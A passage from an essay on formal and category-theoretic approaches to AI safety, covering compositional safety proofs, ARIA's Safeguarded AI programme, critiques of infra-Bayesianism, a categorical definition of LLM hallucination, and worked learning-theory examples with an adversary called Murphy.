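Category theorists don't deny any of this, and Libkind and Myers allowed for it when they set out DOTS. They reply that a good theory should identify which properties carry over to the whole, and under what conditions.

The main method is assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s. Engineers state what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put this in categorical form. For a machine in state $s$ that receives input $i$, let $u(s,i)$ be its next state and $v(s)$ its output. Let $\varphi$ pick out the safe states, $\alpha$ the inputs that meet the assumption, and $\gamma$ the outputs that meet the guarantee. The engineers have to prove that

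$$\varphi(s)\wedge\alpha(i)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,i)),\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s)).$$

In words, a machine in a safe state produces an acceptable output, and it stays safe if it gets an acceptable input. The engineers then check that, given the wiring, the components' guarantees and their own assumptions about the outside world together imply every component's assumptions. If so, and all the components start in safe states, the whole system stays safe.

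This works even when two machines take each other's outputs as inputs, so that each one's safety depends on the other's. Both start in safe states, so their first outputs are acceptable. Each machine therefore gets an acceptable input and is still safe at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

In the clinic, the emailing agent is safe assuming the text it receives contains no patient details. That assumption held while the agent worked alone, so nobody needed to write it down. The agent that reads records may guarantee that its answers are accurate, but not that they leave patient details out. That guarantee doesn't imply the emailing agent's assumption, so the wiring check fails before anyone runs the system. The clinic could then put a filter between the two agents, prove that it removes patient details, and check the wiring again.

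The weakness is that somebody has to think of the assumption. Spera instead proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined abilities include one of the smallest unsafe sets. Checking a new group against a list of those sets is quick, but compiling the list can be very hard, and the list is only as good as the written rules about which abilities lead to which others.

For some properties, engineers also need to know how strongly the components affect one another. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for a textbook about flies. One program charged 0.998 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 1.27 times the first seller's. Either rule gives a fixed price if the competitor's price is fixed, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, and the biologist Michael Eisen watched it pass $23 million. To prevent this, the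 product of the two multipliers must be at most one.

Capucci and Myers prove a condition of this kind for systems of differential equations. A disturbed component tends to return to rest. Connecting it to others uses up some of that tendency, and the whole system is stable as long as "enough slack" remains. They use category theory to observe that a machine with a safety certificate has the same mathematical form as a machine without one, so the rule for joining machines also works for certified ones. But this general construction did not cover the stability result, which they had to develop separately. They leave practical implementations to future work.

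Computer scientists also find such conditions without category theory. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) gives a theorem for combining safety proofs of separate program modules, even proofs obtained by different techniques, provided the modules' interfaces fit. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (2026) shows that two message-exchanging systems stay safe when joined if the participants that connect them never have a choice between sending and receiving, and gives counterexamples without that condition. The reply to the objection is therefore sound, but most of it supports compositional reasoning in general. Category theory would add a way to state the rules once for all kinds of model, so that researchers need not find them again for each.

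Zhang and colleagues took a cruder approach. They built a monitor that tracks which updates might interact and checks them when an agent is about to act on them together. It cut the failure rate to 1.27% or less on all three of their benchmarks while checking only a fifth to a third of the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't guarantee anything in advance, but a company could use it with agents that nobody knows how to model mathematically.

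Jade's work for the CyberCat Institute (2024) shows how much remains to be done. Jade considers a machine that would stay in its safe states if left alone, but whose neighbours can push it out of them. Jade proposes tracing every route by which the machine's influence can pass through its neighbours and return. Any loop makes the number of routes infinite, so the approach doesn't yet offer a way to use less computation than working through the combined system by brute force. Jade calls the proof that the approach is correct "half-completed".

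Even a finished proof would apply to a model of the world, which may be inaccurate. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) acknowledges that when an agent's safety depends on its preferences, the accuracy of its world model limits how safe it can be. ARIA tries to reduce this risk by asking for guarantees that keep the chance of harm below an agreed limit in every model in a class. Widening the class eases the problem of non-realizability but makes the guarantee harder to prove.

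### Finding the Right Abstractions

Category theorists and AI safety researchers had tried to work together before ARIA's programme began. In May 2021, Topos Institute held an online meeting called Finding the Right Abstractions, on six days over three weeks. David Spivak of Topos organised it with two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. In his talk there, *Cultivating Strategies*, Spivak (2021) mentioned that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid $50,000 for the meeting. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) describes a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists had tools and were looking for important problems, while many people in AI safety felt they lacked good abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation.

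The AI safety researchers wanted to know how to control the risk that AI poses to human survival, and how to prove causal relationships from statistical data alone. The category theorists asked broader questions, such as what a thing is and what makes something alive. Toby St Clere Smithe, a computational neuroscientist, had a more practical interest. In *Compositional Active Inference* (2021), he described looking for a "compositional lingua franca" that would let researchers connect their models and stop reinventing one another's concepts.

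The category theorists and the AI safety researchers often talked past each other. Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist who recorded the meeting, gives examples in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. When someone from AI safety said they wanted to control AI, a category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized philosophically with the category theorists, but he could see why this was frustrating. In most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists made no explicit attempt to move from questioning the concepts to offering tools. Valeria de Paiva, one of their own speakers, asked what the abstractions were supposed to be right for, and how anyone would know. Hirsh suggested another summit, called Testing the Right Abstractions, where both groups would apply some of the ideas and see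 whether any worked.

Little joint work can be traced to the meeting. MIRI's *June 2021 Newsletter* (2021) recommended Garrabrant's talk there as probably the best introduction to finite factored sets for most people, but he had developed that theory beforehand. The clearest connection to later work is through the people involved. The organisers had given participants a video in which David Dalrymple discussed where category theory might help with AI safety, and Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI. Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers, who both spoke at the meeting, were due to write a 300-page account of the programme's theory with several colleagues by September 2026, according to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth. They might well have worked on it without the meeting.

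Baez told a category theory forum in March 2026 that most people who work on both AI safety and category theory are involved in ARIA's programme, but that it is "not exactly" about alignment. The programme aims to let people tell an AI precisely what they want done and check that the AI has done it. That goal is much closer to what the category theorists at the 2021 meeting knew how to do than to the AI safety researchers' questions about agency.

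## The case that much of this work renames what was already known

Some of the most detailed criticism of these frameworks comes from people who tried to learn or use them. David Matolcsi, a pure mathematician by training, spent a three-and-a-half-month fellowship studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as his mentor, and came away mostly critical. Several applied category theorists worry that people in their own field can spend years on a new formalism and end up with only what was already known.

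### Three months with infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel's original posts open with problems about agents and continue with many pages of formulas. Matolcsi at first assumed that the formulas solved a large part of these problems, but he found mostly definitions, theory-building and conjectures. He looked for good properties that people had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but could not prove for AIXI, and very rarely found one. When Wentworth later asked for an explanation of the theory's major results, Matolcsi replied in *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* that he didn't know of many.

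He did not blame Kosoy for this, since the problems were hard and essentially two people had worked on them for a few years. He thought infra-Bayesianism improved on classical learning theory in the non-realizable case, though he couldn't tell by how much. But it did not yet help with traps, which he considered the most serious flaw in AIXI as a model of a real agent.

The central idea of infra-Bayesianism is not new either. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that the theory borrows from imprecise probability, which mostly decision theorists and economists had been using. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for someone who judges each option by its worst case over a set of probability distributions. Infra-Bayesianism combines this approach with a theory of learning, so anything new has to come from the combination.

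The theory is also very hard to learn. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy thought only three people fully understood the original posts, and that after three months Matolcsi himself was still far from doing so. He found infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension in which hypotheses describe the physical world and not just the agent's inputs, even harder. Its basic objects are probability distributions over convex sets of probability distributions over sets of sets of computations, and he struggled greatly to work out even the simplest toy example.

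The theory is so hard that few outsiders can check what it has achieved. The difficulty doesn't show that the theory is empty, since plenty of good mathematics is just as hard. Matolcsi thought people believed the theory had produced more results than it had, and recalled some young researchers asking him whether they could already integrate several competing scientific theories into a single infra-Bayesian model. He also noticed that mathematicians who became worried about AI tended to choose infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical option, as he had done himself. He advised newcomers to spend some time attacking the problems in their own way first.

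Wentworth offered $500 to anyone who would explain the theory in the language of game theory, hoping to make it easier to approach. Other people added $980. About six weeks later, no entry had done exactly what he asked, but he awarded 75% of the prize money to Matolcsi's introduction. It describes a learner playing against a malevolent opponent called Murphy, who knows the learner's whole policy and does as much damage as certain laws permit. The learner doesn't know these laws at first and has to discover from experience what Murphy cannot do. Wentworth thought this was the best conceptual explanation so far, but withheld the rest because Matolcsi had not connected the concepts to the mathematics.

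The bounty shows that a theorist in a neighbouring programme found the original posts hard enough to offer money for a different explanation, and that someone could convey the main idea without formulas. It is poor evidence that the theory merely renames things. Few people may have understood the theory well enough to write the entry Wentworth wanted, and $1,480 may not have been enough to tempt those who did. Even a perfect translation into game theory would not have settled the question, because people can translate a theory whether or not it has strong theorems.

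Matolcsi's other major doubt is whether theorems about ideal agents, even plentiful ones, would help us predict the first dangerous AI systems. The perfect chess machine that Shannon described would never fall for scholar's mate, a checkmate in four moves. Garry Kasparov plays somewhat like that machine, so we can predict that he won't fall for it either, without studying his brain. Kosoy hopes to learn about powerful AI in the same way, by proving things about an ideal agent that it approximates. Matolcsi asks whether British generals would have predicted Napoleon's movements any better if they had understood the difference between a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian one. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, but he was too far from either ideal for the difference to matter. Matolcsi expects the first AI systems that could defeat humanity to be just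 as far from both ideals. That is a guess, and Kasparov shows that intensive training can bring a player close to an ideal, at least within one game.

### Doubts among category theorists

Downes (2024) opened a discussion on a category theory forum, *ACT pedagogy and hype (cross post)*, by quoting a complaint from another member, Patrick Nicodemus. Category theory has a long record of success in algebraic topology, algebraic geometry and the theory of programming languages. Nicodemus argued that its use in machine learning, systems modelling and engineering deserves more scrutiny, because there is much less evidence that it works there. He was unpersuaded by many of the field's accomplishments but rarely said so, because constantly challenging colleagues seemed uncollegial. If others keep quiet for the same reason, people outside the field hear less criticism of it than people inside it have.

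Nicodemus cited a textbook by Spivak, which he thought sometimes used diagrams for purely aesthetic reasons. Kevin Carlson, another member, replied that drawing labelled boxes and arrows is a rigorous way to define a category. Nicodemus agreed, but pointed out that the diagram in question then defines the category with two objects and one arrow between them. The labels contain all the information about the world, but they don't affect which category is defined.

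Ryan Wisnesky, who started a database company that uses Spivak's ideas, had seen something similar in software. The first time he ran one of the operations for moving data, it turned {Alice, Bob, Charlie} into {1, 2, 3}. This was mathematically correct, because each set has three elements and category theorists treat such sets as interchangeable, but it was useless to anyone who needed the names. Wisnesky said that Spivak had no way of knowing this, and that it took a postdoctoral position with Spivak to explain the problem fully and explore its consequences.

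Baez, who is far more optimistic about the field, conceded in the same discussion that much of it might be called "hopefully eventually applied category theory". It had taken him ten years to get to the point of helping people create useful software with category theory. Some people he knew had read introductory textbooks hoping to apply it to their own work, and found that it was not that easy.

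Others expect less of category theory. In *Evil*, another thread on the forum, Magnus (2024) asked whether people might use applied category theory to do great harm. Cole Comfort replied that the overwhelming majority of research in category theory would produce nothing of concrete value, good or bad, for a very long time. In *The mythology of category theory*, Cook (2026) repeats the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan's remark that category theory is straightforwardly useful for some purposes but the "mythology" around it is mostly wishful thinking. Cook takes the mythology to be the idea that category theory "can deliver specific outputs without specific inputs".

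Carette (2024), in *Modelling with categories*, asked what we can learn about things we care about once we have a natural notion of a map from one to another, so that they form a category. We can ask whether the category has properties that category theorists study, but someone still has to show that the answers matter to people who already cared about the things themselves.

### Four tests

The following questions help to tell a productive abstraction from a relabelling:

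1. Does the framework give an external result?
2. Could someone state and prove its results just as briefly without it?
3. Do the results use its full generality?
4. Could any observation have counted against it?

The distinction between internal and external results comes from an exchange between Matolcsi and Kosoy in the comments on *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*. Kosoy had objected that infra-Bayesian physicalism did have some theorems, though not major ones. Matolcsi admitted that he had been somewhat unfair, and used complex analysis, the study of functions of numbers that may involve the square root of −1, to explain what he thought was missing. Cauchy's integral formula, one of the field's best-known results, gives the value of a well-behaved function anywhere inside a circle from its values on the circle. This is an internal result because only people already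 interested in such functions would want it.

The prime number theorem is an external one. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, then

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{\pi(x)}{x/\ln x}=1.$$

The formula $x/\ln x$ gives an estimate of about 72,382 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498, so the estimate is about 8% too low, and at a billion it is about 5% too low. Carl Friedrich Gauss had suspected a law of this kind in the 1790s, and in 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved it with complex analysis. Their proofs gave people who cared only about primes a reason to learn about complex functions and to value the results in complex analysis that the proofs depend on.

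Matolcsi credited infra-Bayesianism with one external result, on Newcomb's problem. In this thought experiment, a reliable predictor puts a fortune in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone and leave a small sum in an open one. People could have asked, long before infra-Bayesianism, how a learner might discover that it pays to leave the small sum. One reader of Matolcsi's criticisms thought the infra-Bayesian answer was circular. In the original version of that answer, theorists declare every case in which the prediction is wrong to be infinitely good for the learner, so that Murphy, the imagined adversary who picks the worst case, never chooses it. The reader thought they might as well exclude those cases by hand.

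Kosoy answered that newer versions do without this device, and that the important difference is in how much reward the learners get. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the right choice if it plays the original problem repeatedly, but it fails to reach the best reward in some other games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the predictor meets a certain condition. These other games make the example stronger than Matolcsi's description suggests.

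Kosoy also thinks the distinction between internal and external results is fuzzier than Matolcsi implies. Most of complex analysis is internal for someone who cares only about primes, but the same results are external if complex functions are the natural way to state the original problem. Kosoy's original problem is to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to be part of that theory, not just a tool for finding it. Infra-Bayesian results about bandit problems, which may look internal, could be steps towards guarantees so strong that any algorithm meeting them would be close to human-level AI. If only direct applications to existing, competitive AI systems count as external, Kosoy is comfortable with the programme having no external results for a long time.

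Kosoy is right that what counts as external can change. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about where a certain complex function equals zero, and mathematicians had to prove that it is equivalent to a statement about how accurately one can estimate the number of primes. If a theorem counted as external just because its framework is meant to be part of a theory of agents, every theorem from any framework with that aim would count. An infra-Bayesian theorem should count once someone has translated it into a statement about what a learner will gain or avoid in an environment that can be described without infra-Bayesian terms.

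The prime number theorem also shows why it matters how short an argument could be without a framework. In the late 1940s Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that avoid complex analysis, but these are more intricate, and most textbooks still use complex functions. A similar question arose about infra-Bayesianism. The examples in *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* compared it with Bayesian beliefs plus a decision theory that does badly on problems like Newcomb's. A reader asked why one should not keep the Bayesian beliefs and switch to a better decision theory, or whether infra-Bayesianism's only advantage was being "more beautiful". The reply was that its main advantage lies in non-realizable problems, so those are the problems to compare them on.

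Generality is worth having when people use it. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that if a process always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it in any space without gaps leads to the one point it leaves unchanged. Mathematicians use this to show that many differential equations have solutions. Computer scientists use it to show that a standard method in reinforcement learning converges on the correct values of an agent's options. The theorem covers both because it assumes nothing specific to either. By contrast, if people only ever apply a theorem about all categories to sets and functions, it could have been stated for just those, and more people could have read it.

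An observation can refute the claim that a theorem describes a real agent or a trained network, though not the theorem itself. For example, computational mechanics implies that a network trained to predict certain sequences will contain a particular geometric pattern, and an experiment could fail to find it. By contrast, no behaviour could count against the claim that every agent maximises some utility function.

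Matolcsi considered infra-Bayesian physicalism a failure because its agents cannot treat anything as worse than nothing. Such an agent would torment people for eons in return for an ice cream. Kosoy regards this as a serious problem. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that in a finite universe the torment would take up room that the agent could use for something good. But the flaw is also a sign that the theory has content, because merely renaming known ideas would not have led its inventors to a conclusion they didn't want.

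Useful work can still fail this last test, since no observation could have refuted Codd's relational model.

### A definition of hallucination

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use category theory to define hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. For a person in a situation $h$, with a question to ask, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of statements that an idealised person could draw from reliable documents. Let $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ be the set of statements that a reader could find in the model's possible answers. The model does not hallucinate if

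$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

In other words, the documents must support everything in the model's answers. Suppose someone asks what photosynthesis needs, and the documents list light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" passes, although incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. A refusal to answer always passes, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Correct programming advice from a shop's customer-service chatbot fails if the shop's documents don't cover programming.

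Floridi and colleagues put this in categorical form with a diagram whose objects are sets and whose arrows are relations between them. One route through the diagram leads from the person's situation through the documents to a set of statements. The other goes through a prompt, the trained model and its output. The condition compares the two routes.

Their main use of category theory beyond this concerns ambiguous prompts. Suppose two passengers type "Can I get a refund?" into an airline's chatbot, one because the airline cancelled the flight and the other because of a change of plan. The chatbot receives the same prompt from both, so it can safely state only what the documents support in both situations. If $p(h')$ is the prompt that a person in situation $h'$ types, the safe answers to a prompt $c$ are

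$$\bigcap_{h'\,:\,p(h')=c}P_{\text{human}}(h').$$

Floridi and colleagues identify this set as a right Kan extension, a standard construction for extending one arrow along another as far as some condition allows. They prove that a model that stays within the set does not hallucinate, and that the converse holds if no two situations lead to the same prompt. The proof needs only two facts: an intersection lies inside each of the intersected sets, and the intersection of a single set is the set itself.

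Using relations also causes a problem, because a relation records which answers are possible but not how likely they are. A language model that samples its words in the ordinary way gives every word some chance, however small, so its possible answers about photosynthesis include one that mentions soil. Taken literally, the condition would fail for almost every question unless developers excluded unlikely words. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out probabilities, and suggest adding them with a more elaborate kind of category. One could also just require the chance of an unsupported statement to stay below, say, one per cent.

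They raise the main objection themselves, asking whether a flow chart or ordinary set theory would have done as well. Part of their answer is that people argue about language models using loaded words such as "understanding", and a formal map of the two routes lets them see exactly where they disagree. They add that the categorical version is easy to extend, for instance to probabilities, and connects their work with other category-theoretic research on language models.

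The map may well help people argue more clearly, but they could draw the same map with sets and arrows, without Kan extensions. The extensions would matter if they led to a result, but the paper derives none from them. Its central claim is that hallucination is intrinsic to language models because they have no experience of the world. The diagram has an arrow for experience from the person to the world and none from the model, but only because Floridi and colleagues drew it that way. When other researchers report that models can link words to images, they reply that images are just more content made by people. They treat data from a robot's sensors in much the same way, so it is hard to say what evidence could count against their claim.

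The categorical part of the paper therefore fails all four tests. But it is easy to criticize because the paper is mainly a philosophical argument. This failure is not evidence against infra-Bayesianism or DOTS.

### What better notation is worth

A new notation can be valuable even if it leads to no new theorems. Arabic numerals gave new names to numbers the Romans already had, but they let far more people do arithmetic, because multiplying 47 by 29 is easier than multiplying XLVII by XXIX.

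Advocates of category theory make a similar case for it. Cook (2019), in *How category theory is applied*, quotes the philosopher Colin McLarty on cohomology, a mathematical tool for studying shapes, among other things. McLarty says that cohomology does not solve the hard problems but "clears away tangled multitudes of individually trivial problems", so that the hard ones stand out. Unification helps in the same way, because people who recognise that a hundred small problems share one pattern can solve them all at once.

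Deranged Mathematician's *Is Category Theory Practical?* gives a more concrete example, the way the mathematics program Sage handles maps between algebraic structures. A user can define a map that sends even whole numbers to 0 and odd ones to 1, and separately define matrices. Sage can then work out how to turn a matrix of whole numbers into a matrix of zeros and ones. Deranged Mathematician thinks this should count as an application of category theory even though it doesn't really use any theorems. Downes makes a larger claim, that only category theory made it possible for programmers in languages such as Scala to run code on many processors at once with hardly any changes.

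These examples answer the demand that a framework must produce new theorems. Evidence is still needed, and each example provides it, because somebody can now do a task with less work and an outsider can check that. In the thread that Magnus started, Rémy Tuyéras wrote that if a categorical method is hard for people in another field to learn, the only option is to build it into software and show that it performs better than the alternatives.

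Baez sets a similar standard in the same thread. He considers mathematics applied when it affects people who don't care about it and typically don't know it is affecting them. The crucial step is "when you no longer need to mention the math". SQL reached that point long ago, and Baez hopes the software he and his colleagues are building for epidemiologists will too. But if it does, its users won't be able to tell how much of its success is due to category theory and how much to good programmers working closely with experts on disease. Finding out would require a comparison with software that equally good people had built without category theory.

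## Does infra-Bayesianism guarantee more than classical learning theory?

Kosoy and Appel devised infra-Bayesianism largely for non-realizable problems, in which the learner's hypotheses leave out the true environment. To find out what a learner gains from it in such cases, Matolcsi worked out what infra-Bayesianism and classical learning theory can each guarantee in a few very simple environments. He published the results in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), a technical companion to his criticisms.

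### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

Suppose a learner chooses on every turn between two actions, X and Y. X has a loss of 0 and Y has a loss of 1. After each action the learner sees a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect the loss. The learner should play X every time.

Suppose also that every hypothesis in the learner's class is a bandit, so that the chance of observing a 1 depends only on its latest action. Matolcsi considers a learner that plays Y for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, they match the pattern for the first $k$ turns with probability $2^{-k}$, so the learner plays Y twice on average. The worst possible bias raises this average only to about 2.2. The learner therefore has very low regret in every environment in its class. But if the observations do alternate,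 it plays Y forever.

To make this precise, Matolcsi measures the loss over a whole lifetime as

$$L_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on turn $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.999$ the learner has an effective lifetime of about 1,000 turns. A hypothesis class is learnable if there are policies, one for each $\gamma$, whose regret on every hypothesis in the class shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Matolcsi's policy meets this standard for bandits. At $\gamma=0.999$ its regret is about 0.002 if the observations are coin flips. If they alternate, its regret is 1, which is the worst possible.

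A little noise in the environment wouldn't help the learner. Its policy could be to play Y as long as the observations mostly alternate, and coin flips would still break that pattern quickly.

A larger hypothesis class doesn't solve the problem either. Consider environments with finitely many hidden states, where each action moves the environment from one state to another with fixed probabilities and the learner sees only part of the state. These are called finite-state POMDPs, and they are communicating if the learner can always get from any state to any other. The class of communicating finite-state POMDPs includes one that alternates between 0 and 1, so a learner that does well on the whole class must also do well on that pattern. But it can still fail on the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 elsewhere, which begins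 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Although the rule is simple, every hypothesis in the class assigns almost no probability to a long stretch of this sequence.

Matolcsi admits that these policies feel contrived, since nobody would deliberately build a learner that way. They do show that low regret inside a hypothesis class doesn't by itself imply anything about behaviour outside it. One remedy is to require the learner to follow the policy with the lowest expected loss given its prior. Such a learner never plays Y if all its hypotheses agree that its actions can't influence the observations and at least one of them gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability, because replacing Y with X would then always reduce its expected loss.

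That protection disappears once the learner thinks its actions might influence what it sees. Suppose the learner now loses 10 each time it observes a 1. The observations spell out a message in Morse code, saying that a thousand 0s will follow if the learner plays Y until turn 1,000. This turns out to be false, and a new message offers a longer run of 0s for playing Y until turn 10,000. A learner whose prior gives such messages at least an even chance of being true will accept losing 1 on turn $t$ for the chance to avoid losing 10 on turn $10t$, as long as $5\gamma^{9t}>1$. It therefore keeps playing Y for about 18% of its effective lifetime, although none of its hypotheses involves an irreversible mistake.

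### Learning half a pattern

The prior in that example is odd, and a more natural one might avoid the trouble. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves a theorem which implies that Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, learns to predict a 0 at every even position, even if the odd bits are messages saying that the next even bit will be an exception.

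The theorem requires rescaling the predictor's probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to one, a detail that seldom matters elsewhere in the field. The raw probabilities add up to less than one because some programs print a few bits and then stop or run forever without printing more. Lattimore and colleagues showed that without rescaling, the predictor can fail on a sequence as simple as one where each bit in an even position repeats the bit before it.

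Their proof relied on an unpublished result that other mathematicians had told them about. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) couldn't find a public version, and gave a new proof for a slightly narrower set of rules in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. They also showed that a rule is much harder to learn when it determines only half the bits. If a 100-bit program generates the entire sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to roughly 69 over the whole sequence, plus a constant. If only the bits in even positions follow a rule, the total for those bits can be infinite, even though each error on them eventually becomes tiny.

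Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with someone who sees the sun rise every morning and also receives a daily message from a black box. The probability this person gives to the sun failing to rise tomorrow shrinks towards zero. Yet for some sequences of messages, the product of the probabilities of a sunrise on all future days is zero. No computer program could generate such a sequence, so this is hardly a practical worry. But it shows that confidence about each next step doesn't imply confidence about the whole future, which a guarantee against an irreversible catastrophe would require.

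Lattimore and colleagues left the noisy version open, and it is still unsolved for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. If each even bit is 0 with probability 80%, independently of everything else, nobody has yet proved that the predictor learns to give 0 a probability of 80% on those bits. Matolcsi guessed that it does but that a proof would be hard. He also thought that showing an ideal learner can notice a pattern in every second bit shouldn't require a hard theorem. People learn that a hot stove burns without a complete theory of the universe, and infra-Bayesianism tries to build that ability into its hypotheses.

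### Laws and Murphy

An infra-Bayesian learner's hypotheses are laws, which describe some regularities of the environment and assign no probabilities to the rest. "Every even bit is 0" and "every even bit has an 80% chance of being 0" are both complete laws. The learner prepares for the worst that Murphy, an imagined adversary, can do within the law.

The simplest laws are infra-bandits. An ordinary bandit has one probability distribution over observations for each action, while an infra-bandit has a credal set for each action, from which Murphy picks a distribution on every turn. In one of Matolcsi's examples, playing X gives observation 1 a probability between 17% and 31%, while playing Y guarantees only that observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. If observation 1 is a disaster, the learner should play X, because Murphy can then cause it at most 31% of the time. If the learner plays Y,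 Murphy can make the disaster certain by giving observations 2 and 3 a probability of zero each, which keeps them equally likely.

An infra-POMDP works the same way but also has hidden states. Murphy chooses the distribution of the next state from a credal set that depends on the current state and the learner's action. Because he knows the learner's whole policy, he may give the learner good outcomes for a while if that teaches it something he can exploit later.

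Write $\Theta$ for a law, $\pi$ for the learner's policy and $\psi$ for a strategy that the law permits Murphy to use. The learner's regret is

$$R(\pi,\Theta)=\max_{\psi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\psi}[L_\gamma]\;-\;\min_{\pi'}\,\max_{\psi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi',\psi}[L_\gamma].$$

The first term is the loss that Murphy can inflict on this learner, and the second is the loss he could inflict on someone who knew the law from the start and chose the best policy for it. That person would not know what Murphy would do within the law, so this benchmark is less demanding than the classical one, which is the best policy for someone who knows the true environment.

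Preparing for the worst case can help even in a single decision. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb imagines a powerful predictor, Omega, who will ask one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The player can refuse to bet, or can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with who will win expects to gain 5 cents, and accepts. But Omega foresees the player's answers and, if the player would get either question wrong, asks one of those. This happens three times out of four, so the Bayesian loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian who assigns no probabilities to Omega's choice sees that every bet loses money in the worst case, and refuses. A Bayesian would also refuse if they had thought to suspect Omega.

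### What an infra-Bayesian learner can learn

Kosoy proved that every class of infra-bandits is learnable, and Matolcsi sketches why. The learner usually plays whichever action has had the lowest average loss so far. It also tries the other actions, less and less often but without ever stopping.

Suppose that, under the law, Murphy can inflict an average loss of at most $c$ on someone who always plays the best action, $a$. Each time the learner tries $a$, Murphy has to choose from the credal set for $a$, so the average loss from $a$ eventually falls to at most $c$, plus a small error. Murphy may make another action look better for a while, but if that action's average loss then rises above that of $a$, the learner switches back. Its favourite action therefore never has an average loss much above $c$, and the extra loss from exploring becomes negligible over a long life, so the regret goes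 to zero.

Matolcsi uses the same policy to prove that ordinary bandits are learnable. The infra-Bayesian theorem proves that this familiar algorithm also works against a much stronger adversary, but it doesn't provide a new algorithm.

Kosoy also proved the corresponding theorem for finite-state communicating infra-POMDPs. "Communicating" now means, roughly, that the learner can get from any state to any other no matter what Murphy does.

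With the original costs, these theorems rule out Matolcsi's first failure. One infra-bandit in the class permits any outcome. Under that law, Murphy could make the observations alternate, and a learner that fails this way would play Y forever, while someone who knew the law would play X. The learner's regret would be 1, so it would not have learned the class.

The failure returns if the learner's loss also depends on the observations. Suppose the learner loses 10 each time it sees a 1 and, for simplicity, that each law gives the same range for the chance of a 1 whichever action the learner takes. If the top of the range is 99% or less, Murphy can't keep alternating for long, and the learner wastes at most about 200 turns on average. If the top is higher, Murphy has no reason to alternate, because showing a 1 as often as possible makes the learner lose at least 9.9 per turn on average, whereas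 alternating makes it lose only 6 (5 from the 1s and 1 from playing Y). The learner therefore has low regret under all these laws, yet it still plays Y forever in an environment that happens to alternate.

### The square-free sequence

Infra-POMDPs do better, because they can describe part of a pattern. No finite-state law generates the square-free sequence, but one of them says that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0 and leaves the other positions to Murphy. A counter that goes from 1 to 36 and starts again is enough to keep track of it. The proportion of positions that the law leaves free is

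$$1-\tfrac14-\tfrac19+\tfrac1{36}=\tfrac23,$$

while the proportion of square-free positions is $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.608.

Suppose a learner has this law in its class but plays Y whenever the observations follow the square-free sequence. Murphy has two main options under the law, still at a cost of 10 for each 1:

| What Murphy does | Average cost of the 1s | Cost of playing Y | Total per turn |
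|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a 1 at every free position | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Shows a 1 only at square-free positions | 6.08 | 1 | 7.08 |

Murphy gives up 0.59 per turn by sticking to the square-free sequence and gains 1 by tricking the learner into playing Y, so the learner's regret is at least 0.41 per turn compared with always playing X. That regret doesn't shrink over a longer life, so a learner that has learned this class can't have the failure. A classical learner whose hypotheses are all ordinary finite-state environments isn't protected from it.

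The argument depends on how closely the law fits the sequence. If each 1 meant a loss of 20, Murphy would give up about 1.17 per turn to gain 1, and this law would no longer rule out the failure. Adding to the law that positions divisible by 25 also have a 0 reduces the free positions to 64% and makes the trick worthwhile for Murphy again, but the counter then has to go up to 900. As Matolcsi understands it, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class of laws small enough for a learner to handle could approximate every environment it is likely to meet about this closely. He does not know how to make "likely to meet" precise, and he doubts that theory will help much.

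### Worlds that are too kind

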